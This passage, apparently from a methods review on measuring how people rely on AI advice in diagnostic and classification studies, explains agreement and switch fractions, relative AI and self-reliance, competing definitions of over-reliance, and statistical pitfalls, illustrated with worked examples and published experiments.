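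The order of the AI's errors matters for a similar reason. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after the first 20 of 30 trials. The share of good final moves fell from 70% just before the drop to 21% in the next five trials, then recovered only to 33% in the last five. An average over all 30 trials would not show this fall and partial recovery.

Payment gives participants a reason to care about the answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) paid £0.10 for each correct decision because trust and reliance matter only when people have something to lose. Küper et al. did not compensate their dermatologists, while Bernstein et al. told their radiologists that senior colleagues would compare their performance. It is unclear how much any of this changes switching. But if payment depends only on the final answer, readers have little reason to take care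 over the first one.

Researchers also have to decide what to tell participants about the AI's accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, told people solving visual puzzles that the AI had been correct about 76% of the time. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that each system scored above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

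Kunar and Watson tested the effect of such statements with marks that were visible from the start. A mild warning that wrong marks could cause people to miss a cancer made no difference. In a second experiment, they gave participants a stronger warning, saying that the marks were often incorrect and that participants should ignore them. When the marks were wrong, these participants missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than participants encouraged to use the marks, and they did just as well when the marks were right. When only 10% of images contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Since the warning included an order to ignore the marks, it's hard to say how much of the effect came from knowing that they were unreliable.

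### Counting the usable trials

In a study with 50 two-category images and an AI that is wrong on 10 of them, a reader who is right unaided on 7 of those 10 has seven chances to be misled. Each switch to the AI's wrong answer raises that reader's rate of being misled by 14 percentage points, so we can't confidently say that a reader misled twice (29%) is more easily misled than one misled once (14%).

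Readers may get even fewer than seven chances to be misled, because they tend to struggle with the same images as the AI. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists were right unaided in 67% of the trials in which the AI was right, but in only 51% of those in which it was wrong. The 223 dermatologists completed 5,352 trials, which gave them 569 chances to be misled, or about 2.6 each, and 1,384 chances to accept a correction. In nearly two-thirds of the trials, their unaided answer matched the AI's.

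Standard sample size calculations can miss this problem when they determine only the number of participants. *Knowing About Knowing* calculated that it needed 244 participants, recruited 314 and excluded 65 who failed an attention check. But each participant completed 16 trials, so some may have had very few disagreements of the relevant kind.

More images per reader would help, but most clinicians would not agree to as much work as the following experiment required. *Beyond AI advice* reanalysed an experiment in which 21 endoscopists each went through 504 video clips from colonoscopies twice, at least two weeks apart. The AI was wrong or undecided on about 106 of the clips.

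### Repeated readers and repeated images

Twenty readers with seven trials each give 140 trials, but trials from the same reader are correlated because a reader who defers to the AI once is likely to do so again. If that correlation is 0.2, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 64 independent trials.

The trials also come from only ten images. If one contains a harmless shadow that looks like a tumour, it may mislead half the readers. With 14 trials per image and the same correlation of 0.2, the shared images alone would reduce the 140 trials to the equivalent of 39 independent ones. Recruiting more readers doesn't solve the problem, because they would all see the same ten images.

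A mixed-effects logistic model can account for both kinds of repetition. It treats the log-odds of switching in each trial as the sum of an overall level, an adjustment for the reader, an adjustment for the image, and the effect of whatever the researchers are testing, such as a new display. The model estimates how much readers and images vary and widens the uncertainty around the result accordingly.

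Many analyses account for correlation between one reader's answers, but not between different readers' answers about the same image. Baltay and colleagues used generalised estimating equations, which estimate an average effect while allowing for correlation between one student's answers. They acknowledge that they did not run a model with both reader and image effects. Liu's trial-level analyses also cluster the standard errors by participant. These methods can support conclusions about new readers of the same images, but they understate the uncertainty about new images.

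Researchers who report a simple percentage must either pool the trials or average the readers' rates. Suppose one reader has nine chances to be misled and switches once, while another has two chances and also switches once. Pooling gives 2 out of 11, or 18%. Averaging the readers' rates of 11% and 50% gives 31%. Pooling gives more weight to readers with more chances, who are the better readers when the rate is for being misled and the weaker ones when it is for accepting corrections. The choice makes little difference in Küper and colleagues' data, where dermatologists kept 85.6% of their right answers when the trials are pooled and 85.1% in Liu's average across participants.

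A reader who has no chance to be misled, or no chance to accept a correction, has no rate for that measure, because the calculation would divide by zero. If every dermatologist had a 51% chance of being right initially on each of the five images with wrong advice, about six of the 223 would get all five wrong and could not be misled. Liu leaves such people out of the average. This is better than recording a zero, which would count them as having resisted the wrong advice. But it removes the weakest readers from the measure of being misled and the strongest from the measure of accepted corrections, so researchers should report how many they left out.

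### Why disagreements are a selected set

Initial disagreements contain a larger share of hard images than the full set does, because competent readers and a good AI agree on the easy ones. This selection is stronger for better readers. Suppose the AI is right on 40 images, 30 of them easy and 10 hard. A specialist misreads four of the hard ones, while a student misreads six hard ones and nine easy ones. After a mistake, both switch to the AI's correct answer 80% of the time on easy images and 30% of the time on hard ones. The specialist will then accept 30% of corrections and the student 60%, although they respond in the same way to any given image. A researcher who looked only at these percentages might wrongly conclude that specialists are less willing to take advice.

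Differences in first answers can also make a group look easy to mislead. Liu reanalysed a trip-planning experiment whose tasks had three levels of complexity. In trials with wrong advice, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the experimental conditions and appeared to depend heavily on complexity. But first answers had varied in much the same way, and once Liu adjusted for them, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant. On average, the wrong advice had lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

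Comparing groups on the same images, with an image effect in the model, removes much of the distortion but not all of it. A specialist who misreads an easy mole may have been careless, while a student may not know what to look for, and the two may respond differently to a correction. Randomly assigning readers to two versions of an AI display gives a fairer comparison, as long as the first answers stay similar in both groups. Researchers should check this throughout the session, since advice on early images can change the first answers on later ones.

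## Calculating the agreement and switch fractions

Each trial in a two-stage study leaves three entries: the reader's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer. Two simple measures of reliance use nothing else. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, defined them as follows:

**Agreement fraction** = trials in which the final answer matches the AI's ÷ all trials

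**Switch fraction** = trials in which the first answer differed from the AI's but the final answer matches it ÷ all trials in which the first answer differed from the AI's

Neither formula includes the correct diagnosis, so researchers can calculate both for images that have no reference standard. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant argued that a budget was too high, and the researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following the advice. They did not have to establish which decision was right. However, neither fraction shows whether the reader was right to follow the AI.

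Both measures are common. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found eight that used the agreement fraction and eight that used the switch fraction, often together.

### A worked example

Suppose that a reader and an AI system each classify the same 100 images as benign or malignant, before the reader sees any advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader right | 60 | 10 |
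| Reader wrong | 20 | 10 |

Each image has only one wrong answer, so the reader and the AI give the same answer on the 10 images that both get wrong. They therefore agree on 70 images and disagree on 30. After seeing the advice, the reader switches to the AI's answer in 14 of the 30 disagreements and keeps the original answer on all 70 images where they agree.

The switch fraction is 14/30, or 0.47. The agreement fraction is (70 + 14)/100, or 0.84.

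Most of that 0.84 has nothing to do with the advice. A final answer can match the AI's because the two agreed from the start, or because the reader switched. If readers never abandon an answer that the AI shares, then:

agreement fraction = initial agreement + (initial disagreement × switch fraction)

In the example, this is 0.70 + (0.30 × 14/30) = 0.84.

The agreement fraction can therefore rank readers in the wrong order if we take it as a measure of how readily they follow advice:

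| | Initial agreement | Switch fraction | Agreement fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reader B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Reader A ignored the AI every time they disagreed and still has the higher agreement fraction. The dermatologists in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* agreed with the AI on 63% of the images before they saw its answers, so their agreement fraction would have been 0.63 even if they had ignored all its advice.

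The formula also helps in reading published results, because any two of the three quantities give the third. In one of Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, participants received advice from several AIs at once. When the AIs were unanimous, the average agreement fraction was 0.94 and the average switch fraction was 0.67. In one condition where the AIs were split, the averages were 0.67 and 0.21.

Working backwards gives an initial agreement of about 0.82 with the unanimous AIs and 0.58 with the split ones. Agreement therefore differed by about 24 percentage points between the two conditions before participants saw any advice, and by 27 points afterwards, so the agreement fractions mostly reflect the initial difference. The switch fractions show that participants were about three times as likely to switch to the advice of a unanimous panel as to that of a split one.

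These estimates are rough because the formula is exact for one reader's trials, or for all readers' trials pooled, but not for averages across readers. Suppose one reader agrees with the AI on nine of ten images and switches on the tenth, while another agrees on five of ten and never switches. Their average initial agreement is 0.70 and their average switch fraction is 0.50, so the formula gives an agreement fraction of 0.85, but the true average is 0.75. When the trials are pooled, there is one switch in six disagreements, and the formula gives the correct 0.75.

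### Where the measures come from

Yin and colleagues devised the two fractions to study how a model's accuracy affects people's willingness to follow it, which they called trust. They recruited laypeople through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person 40 descriptions of speed dates. For each one, participants predicted whether one of the daters would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their own.

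In the first experiment, 1,994 participants saw the same predictions. Some received no figure for the model's accuracy on earlier data, and the others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Participants who read 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest. The stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variation between participants in the agreement fraction and 6.1% in the switch fraction.

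Halfway through, participants learned how accurate they and the model had been. The model had been right 80% of the time, regardless of the accuracy stated at the start. In the second half, the stated accuracy explained only 0.7% of the variation in the agreement fraction and 1.4% in the switch fraction. A bonus of $0.10 for each correct prediction made no significant difference in either half.

The second experiment, with 757 participants, tested whether the stated accuracy still influenced people after they saw the model do very well or very badly. If the model had been right on every task in the first half, participants told it was 90% accurate continued to follow it more than those told it was 60% accurate. If it had been right on only 55% of the tasks, the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect.

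In the third experiment, 1,042 participants saw the model achieve 55%, 80% or 100% accuracy in the first half, and then all saw the same predictions in the second. The model's earlier accuracy affected how often they followed it, though the evidence for this was much stronger in the switch fraction than in the agreement fraction. Among participants who had read that the model was 50% accurate, differences this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for the agreement fraction and less than once in a hundred million times for the switch fraction.

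The formula linking the two fractions suggests why the effect of the advice is harder to see in the agreement fraction. If all participants agreed with the model equally often before seeing the advice, each person's agreement fraction would be a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of their switch fraction, so a statistical test would give the same result for both. In practice, some people's first answers match the model's more often than others' do, which adds variation to the agreement fraction that the advice didn't cause.

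Yin and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for experts or when the stakes are high, as when doctors make life-or-death decisions. Other research with laypeople also shows that switching depends on what people know about an AI's quality. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to detect lies with the help of a low-, medium- or high-quality AI. They switched about equally often with all three when they knew nothing about the AI's quality. Disclosing the quality reduced switching for the low- and medium-quality AIs and left it unchanged for the high-quality one.

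### Switching as the stricter measure

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used the same two measures, as percentages, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They called switching the "stricter measure of trust" because a switch requires a deliberate act. When a participant's first answer matched the AI's prediction, the software automatically made it the final answer, so these trials raised the agreement percentage without a further decision by the participant.

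The 72 participants used census data, such as a person's age, occupation and marital status, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice trials with feedback, they completed 40 trials in which they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the AI's. Participants were right 65% of the time unaided, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's confidence, given as the number of times out of ten that it would be right about similar people.

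Participants who saw the confidence score chose the AI's answer more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see the score followed the AI about equally often at every confidence level. Both the switch and agreement percentages showed this pattern. But seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final answers.

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on which cases participants and the AI disagreed on. When the AI was very confident, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so they had little to gain from following it more. When the AI was unsure, the cases were hard for participants too, and their own answers were no better than the AI's.

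The two measures gave different results in a second experiment. Nine new participants saw a chart of how each attribute had contributed to the AI's prediction, and the researchers compared them with participants from the first experiment who had seen either the confidence score or no extra information. The type of information had a significant effect on the switch percentage but not on the agreement percentage. Switching was highest with the confidence score and about the same in the other two groups. The switching result is uncertain because each group had only nine people, but researchers who had recorded only agreement would have concluded that the information made no difference.

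Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, gave a similar income task to 112 people and asked them how much they had relied on the model. Participants rated their reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29% of the trials where they agreed with the model. Papantonis and Belle conclude that switching is a stronger indicator of reliance than agreement, but argue that neither measure shows trust.

The stricter measure, the switch fraction, also discards a lot of data. In the 100-image example, it uses only 30 of the trials. Participants in the four versions of Papantonis and Belle's experiment switched in 34% to 50% of disagreements, but there were too few disagreements to detect any significant difference between the versions.

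Advice can also affect the other 70 trials. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), 50 laypeople judged whether skin lesions were cancerous and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after seeing an AI's answer. When the AI agreed with them and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by an average of 14 points, which neither fraction measures. A clinician who becomes more certain of a diagnosis might skip a further test, so researchers who collect confidence ratings should also report them for trials where the AI agreed.

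### Abandoning an agreed answer

The simple formula assumes that nobody changes their initial answer when the AI agrees with it. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* reports the counts needed to check this. Each participant judged 15 images, which gave 750 trials.

| First answer | Final answer | 100-image example | *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | Same as the AI's | 70 | 369 |
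| Same as the AI's | Different | 0 | 6 |
| Different | Same as the AI's | 14 | 200 |
| Different | Different | 16 | 175 |

The switch fraction was 200/375, or 0.53, and the agreement fraction was (369 + 200)/750, or 0.76. The simple formula gives 0.77 because it counts the six abandoned answers as agreement. Subtracting their share of all trials, 6/750, corrects this. The dermatologists in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* also rarely abandoned an answer that matched the AI's. When both had been wrong, the dermatologists changed their answer about 1% of the time.

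These changes are rare enough to ignore in most two-stage studies, but answers can vary much more between separate sessions. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compared readers' answers under two conditions with an AI's fixed answers. In 20% of the paired readings, the reader agreed with the AI under one condition and disagreed under the other. Changes in the two directions almost exactly cancelled out, so overall agreement was 55% in both conditions. The paper calls the 20% figure a "switch rate", but it counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't measure how often readers adopted the AI's answer.

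### Dividing by all trials

The denominator is the most common source of confusion. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) defines the "switching rate" as the probability, across all trials, that AI assistance changes a person's decision. In the 100-image example, this rate is 14/100, or 0.14, which is less than a third of the switch fraction. It equals the rise in agreement from 0.70 to 0.84.

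The rate over all trials is a reasonable estimate of how many diagnoses will change if a hospital introduces the system, and clinical papers often report it. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, the AI led doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, so it changed the diagnosis in 5.6% overall. The doctors were right in about 87% of patients unaided, so they may have rarely disagreed with the AI, and the small figure does not mean that they resisted its advice.

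Comparing groups by the rate over all trials is riskier. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, junior radiologists changed their diagnosis in 30.0% of brain MRI cases after receiving AI help, and senior radiologists in 21.2%. The juniors may have been more willing to accept advice, or may have disagreed with the AI more often. If every change was to the AI's answer, the juniors' switch fraction was 0.50 if they initially disagreed with the AI in 60% of cases, and 0.75 if they disagreed in 40%. We can't calculate the switch fraction from the rate over all trials without knowing the initial disagreement rate.

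Zhang and colleagues used both denominators in the same experiment. Half of their participants never saw the AI's prediction and had to decide whether to let the AI answer for them. These participants could not know when they disagreed with the AI, so the researchers divided the number of delegated trials by the number of all trials. For the participants who saw the prediction, the researchers divided the number of switches by the number of disagreements. They found no significant difference between the two percentages, but the comparison is hard to interpret because disagreements tend to occur on harder cases, so the second percentage describes a harder set of cases than the first.

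### More than two categories

With more than two categories, a reader can respond to advice by choosing a third answer. For example, a dermatologist might first diagnose a lesion as a mole, see that the AI suggests melanoma, and settle on seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The advice may well have prompted her to reconsider, but she hasn't adopted it. Under Yin and colleagues' definition, this trial counts as a disagreement without a switch, just as it would if she had kept her first diagnosis.

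*Knowing About Knowing* applied the same definition to questions with four possible answers, with no separate category for changes to a third option. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction more loosely, as how often users "change their initial decision after seeing the AI advice". Taken literally, this wording includes the dermatologist's change. Suppose readers initially disagree with the AI in 40 trials, then adopt its answer in 12 and choose a third answer in 6. The switch fraction is 30% under the strict definition and 45% under the loose one. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the two kinds of change separately.

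Extra categories also create more disagreements. In the 100-image example, the reader and the AI necessarily agreed on the 10 images that both got wrong. With several possible diagnoses, they could give different wrong answers. If they did so on all 10, there would be 40 initial disagreements. The same 14 switches would then give a switch fraction of 0.35 instead of 0.47, and an agreement fraction of 0.74 instead of 0.84.

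When grades are ordered, a reader can move part of the way towards the AI's advice. If a reader changes a knee X-ray from grade 1 to grade 2 after the AI suggests grade 4, this is not a switch under the strict definition. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) is more lenient with numerical estimates and counts any movement towards the advice as reliance. Merging grades can also remove a disagreement. If a reader chooses grade 3 and the AI chooses grade 4, they disagree on the five-grade scale, but both answers become "present" if the researchers later reduce the scale to "absent" and "present".

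### When there are no disagreements

A reader who agrees with the AI on every image has no switch fraction, and a reader with one disagreement can score only 0 or 1. This can affect many participants in the same study. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studied an AI that sometimes withheld its answer. In the first phase, participants who used this AI averaged 1.02 disagreements with it (standard deviation 0.92), compared with 3.05 in the control group. Many of the participants who used this AI therefore probably had no disagreements.

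*Beyond AI advice* had a similar problem when it estimated acceptance by comparing people who saw the AI's advice with people who did not. In some cases, everyone in the group without advice already agreed with the AI, so there were no answers for the advice to change. The researchers counted these cases in the average with an acceptance rate of zero. If the rate is 50% on five cases, adding five of these cases lowers the average to 25%, although nobody rejected any advice on the added cases.

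Leaving the switch fraction blank avoids this distortion, but the two averages may then describe different groups of readers. A reader who agreed with the AI throughout is left out of the average switch fraction but still counts as 1.0 in the average agreement fraction. If there are many such readers, a paper can report high agreement for the whole group alongside a switch fraction based on only a few of its members.

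## Separating helpful from harmful reliance

Readers can follow an AI system equally often and end up with very different results. Suppose that readers A, B and C each classify the 100 images from the worked example, with the same first answers and the same advice. Each is right on 70 images unaided, and the AI is right on 80. Each disagrees with the AI on 30 images and switches to its answer on 14 of them, but each reader switches on a different set of 14. All three therefore have a switch fraction of 0.47 and an agreement fraction of 0.84.

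| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (20 disagreements) | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (10 disagreements) | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Final accuracy | 76% | 84% | 64% |

Every reader keeps the 60 right answers that the AI shares. Reader A gains 10 more by accepting corrections and keeps 6 despite wrong advice, for a total of 76. Reader B is more accurate than the AI, while reader C would have done better without it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers often conflate how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. These three readers show why the two need separate measures.

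### The eight outcomes

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so a trial has eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis group the ways of labelling these outcomes into three views.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
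| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
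| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view leaves out the first answer, so a wrong final answer counts as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was right.

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues' *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). They leave out the four outcomes in which the AI confirms the reader's first answer. If the reader then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether the reader relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when a reader abandons an answer that the AI shares. In the four remaining outcomes, they call over-reliance "incorrect AI reliance" and under-reliance "incorrect self-reliance".

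In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) proposed the dominance view, which separates the harmful influence an AI system can have on human judgement (automation bias) from the helpful influence (algorithm appreciation). They label all eight outcomes, and they use "over-reliance" unusually broadly, for any case in which the reader gives up their own answer for the AI's, even when the AI was right. A dermatologist who corrects a missed melanoma after seeing the advice shows "beneficial over-reliance" in this view and "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' terms. Anyone comparing over-reliance figures from different papers therefore has to check the definitions first.

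*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, links each outcome to a bias that makes it more likely. It associates keeping a wrong answer against correct advice with self-anchoring bias, and making the same mistake as the AI both before and after seeing its advice with automation complacency. These links are plausible hypotheses, but a single outcome doesn't reveal its cause. The paper also associates keeping a right answer against wrong advice with algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to accept advice from a machine, but the reader may simply have seen that the AI was wrong.

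The eight outcomes fit two-category tasks best because they record only whether each answer was right. Suppose a dermatologist diagnoses a mole, the AI suggests a wart, and she changes her diagnosis to a wart, but the biopsy finds melanoma. The AI has changed her mind, yet the trial belongs in the top row of the table, with trials in which she and the AI independently made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues' measures exclude this trial.

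### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies from 2020 to 2025. Ten use the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so their counts describe only research on appropriate reliance.

| Measure | Studies that used it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
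| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

Twenty studies had participants answer before and after the advice, and four used a concurrent design. Two studies used both designs. Fifteen used a real AI system and seven a simulated one. The studies had an average of 309 participants, with a standard deviation of 274.

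Twenty of the 22 studies recruited crowd workers or other novices, and half of the papers listed testing laypeople on tasks outside their expertise as a limitation. Only the study by Cabitza and colleagues used medical diagnosis. Participants in the others judged things like hotel reviews, loan applications and bird species. Researchers who use these measures for imaging are therefore using tools tried mostly on laypeople with little at stake.

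### Three measures for disagreements

Schemmer and colleagues defined a separate measure for each kind of advice:

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = trials in which the first answer was wrong, the advice was right and the reader switched to it ÷ all trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = trials in which the first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the reader kept the first answer ÷ all trials in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

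A third measure covers both kinds of advice:

**Accuracy after initial disagreement** = right final answers after an initial disagreement ÷ all initial disagreements

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 10/20 = 50% | 14/20 = 70% | 4/20 = 20% |
| RSR | 6/10 = 60% | 10/10 = 100% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 16/30 = 53% | 24/30 = 80% | 4/30 = 13% |

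RAIR and RSR are hard to interpret separately. A reader who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and a reader who ignores it all has the opposite. Schemmer and colleagues therefore report the two together and call the pair the "appropriateness of reliance". Scoring 100% on both is only a theoretical optimum, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect. Each rate can take any value between 0 and 100%, so Campagner and colleagues misread the pair when they criticise it as a score that can only be 0 or 1.

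Accuracy after initial disagreement is convenient because it is a single number, but it depends on how often the AI is right. It is the average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of trials behind each. In the example, a reader who accepted all the advice would score 67%, higher than reader A, because the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If the AI were right in only 10, that reader would score 33%. The measure therefore compares readers fairly only if the AI is right in a similar share of their disagreements.

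With more than two categories, this measure also includes disagreements in which the reader and the AI are both wrong. If reader A had disagreed with the AI on all 10 images that both got wrong, and ended up wrong on all of them, the score would fall from 16/30 to 16/40, or 40%, while RAIR and RSR would stay the same.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose a yes-or-no test. They call reliance appropriate only if the final answers are more accurate than both the reader alone and the AI alone. To beat the AI, a reader has to save more right answers from wrong advice than they lose by rejecting correct advice. If readers never abandon an answer that the AI shares, the condition is:

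RSR × trials with a right first answer and wrong advice > (1 − RAIR) × trials with a wrong first answer and correct advice

For reader A, the left side is 6 and the right side is 10, so A finishes four points below the AI. For reader B, the left side is 10 and the right side is 6, so B finishes four points above it. To improve on their own unaided accuracy, readers must gain more right answers by accepting the AI's corrections than they lose by abandoning their own right answers. Reader A does this, gaining 10 and losing 4, but only reader B both improves on their unaided accuracy and beats the AI.

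Campagner and colleagues object that RAIR and RSR are less precise and harder to interpret than rates over all trials, because both are conditional rates, calculated from only some of the trials. In the example, RSR depends on only 10 of the 100 images.

Rates over all trials have their own problems. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, used one in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals, whose tasks ranged from reading knee MRI scans to assessing endoscopy videos. Their measure of appropriate reliance counts the trials in which the reader accepted a correction from the AI, kept a right answer against wrong advice, or corrected a mistake that the AI had also made. It also counts trials in which the reader and the AI were both right and the reader's confidence rose, and those in which both were wrong and it fell. They divide the total by the number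 of trials.

The pooled result was 28%, which they class as poor, but this doesn't mean that the clinicians mishandled 72% of the advice. The AI contradicted the first answer in only 27% of cases. In a two-category task with that rate of disagreement, someone who handled every disagreement perfectly would earn 27 points from those cases, and nearly all the rest of the score would depend on changes in confidence. Reader A could score anything from 16% to 86%, depending on how the confidence ratings changed on the 70 images where the AI agreed. A clinician who was already certain of a right answer could not raise the rating, so that case would lower the score.

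*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) warns that researchers who evaluate clinical AI by trust and reliance may be falling into a "trap".

### An experiment with hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by crowd workers. Each participant classified 16 reviews in a two-stage design and rated their confidence in each answer. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI's prediction. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a base payment, and received feedback only on two training reviews.

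The AI was 86% accurate on reviews in general, but the researchers chose reviews for the experiment so that it was right on exactly half of them. This gave participants many more chances to be misled than a random selection would have. After excluding one participant, the researchers had 100 people who saw only the prediction and 99 who also saw the highlighted words.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted words |
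|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The difference in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the difference in RSR could easily have been chance (p = 0.54). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the change from first to final answers did: accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points with the prediction only and rose by 2.5 points with the highlighted words. Neither group passed the researchers' test of appropriate reliance, because final answers were not significantly more accurate than first answers.

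In the prediction-only group of Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants switched in 30% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong (the RAIR), and in 28% of cases when it was wrong and they were right. They kept their first answer about 70% of the time, whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the group's RSR of 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest otherwise. A high RSR may simply mean that people seldom switch. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study had an even higher RSR of about 85%, but they accepted only 10% of corrections. Separating the ability to recognise good advice from a general reluctance to switch requires signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements.

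People who saw the highlighted words did somewhat better, switching to 39% of correct advice and 31% of wrong advice. The researchers argue that the words did not simply make participants more willing to follow the AI, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. The experiment is too small to support this conclusion, since the uncertainty around the small fall in RSR includes a fall as large as the rise in RAIR.

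Participants also rated their trust in the AI at the end of the experiment. Those who trusted it more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they accepted both correct and wrong advice more often. The highlighted words had no detectable effect on trust.

The task may have been too hard to be a good test. People do only slightly better than chance at spotting these fake reviews, and it is hard to judge advice on a question you can hardly answer yourself. Schemmer and colleagues also acknowledge that asking for a first answer may have made participants stick to it, which would lower RAIR. They suggest instead building a model from other people's unaided answers to estimate what each participant would have said. Participants would then see the advice from the start, but their first answers would only be estimates.

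### How the definition changes the headline

A paper on reader A could report an over-reliance rate of 70%, 40%, 13% or 4%, all from the same answers.

| Definition of over-reliance | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 14/20 = 70% | 10/20 = 50% | 20/20 = 100% |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice | 4/10 = 40% | 0/10 = 0% | 10/10 = 100% |
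| Right answers given up for wrong advice ÷ all initial disagreements | 4/30 = 13% | 0/30 = 0% | 10/30 = 33% |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice ÷ all trials | 4/100 = 4% | 0/100 = 0% | 10/100 = 10% |

The 70% follows the traditional view, and the 40% follows Schemmer and colleagues (100% minus RSR). Raees and Papangelis give the formula with all initial disagreements in an appendix, but this formula does not match the traditional definition in their table of outcomes.

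Medical researchers sometimes report harmful reliance as a share of all trials. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference standard, because one type of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been correct unaided gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The researchers call this a "negative consultation" and note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

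That 7% doesn't measure how well the experts resisted wrong advice, because it also depends on how often they had been correct when the AI was wrong. Some of the changes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions.

The choice of definition can reverse which problem appears worse. In the traditional view, reader A over-relies on 70% of wrong advice and under-relies on only 10 of 80 pieces of correct advice, or 12.5%. A hospital with these figures would probably warn its staff against trusting the AI too much. If only disagreements count, reader A over-relies in 40% of cases and under-relies in 50%, so failing to accept corrections is the larger problem.

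The argument for counting only cases with a right first answer is that the other cases don't show any harm from the advice. Reader B never gave up a right answer, but still has an over-reliance rate of 50% in the traditional view. A reader who never looked at the AI's advice would have the same rate, because it counts only mistakes that the reader and the AI made independently. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between someone misled by the AI's advice and someone who could not have solved the case anyway.

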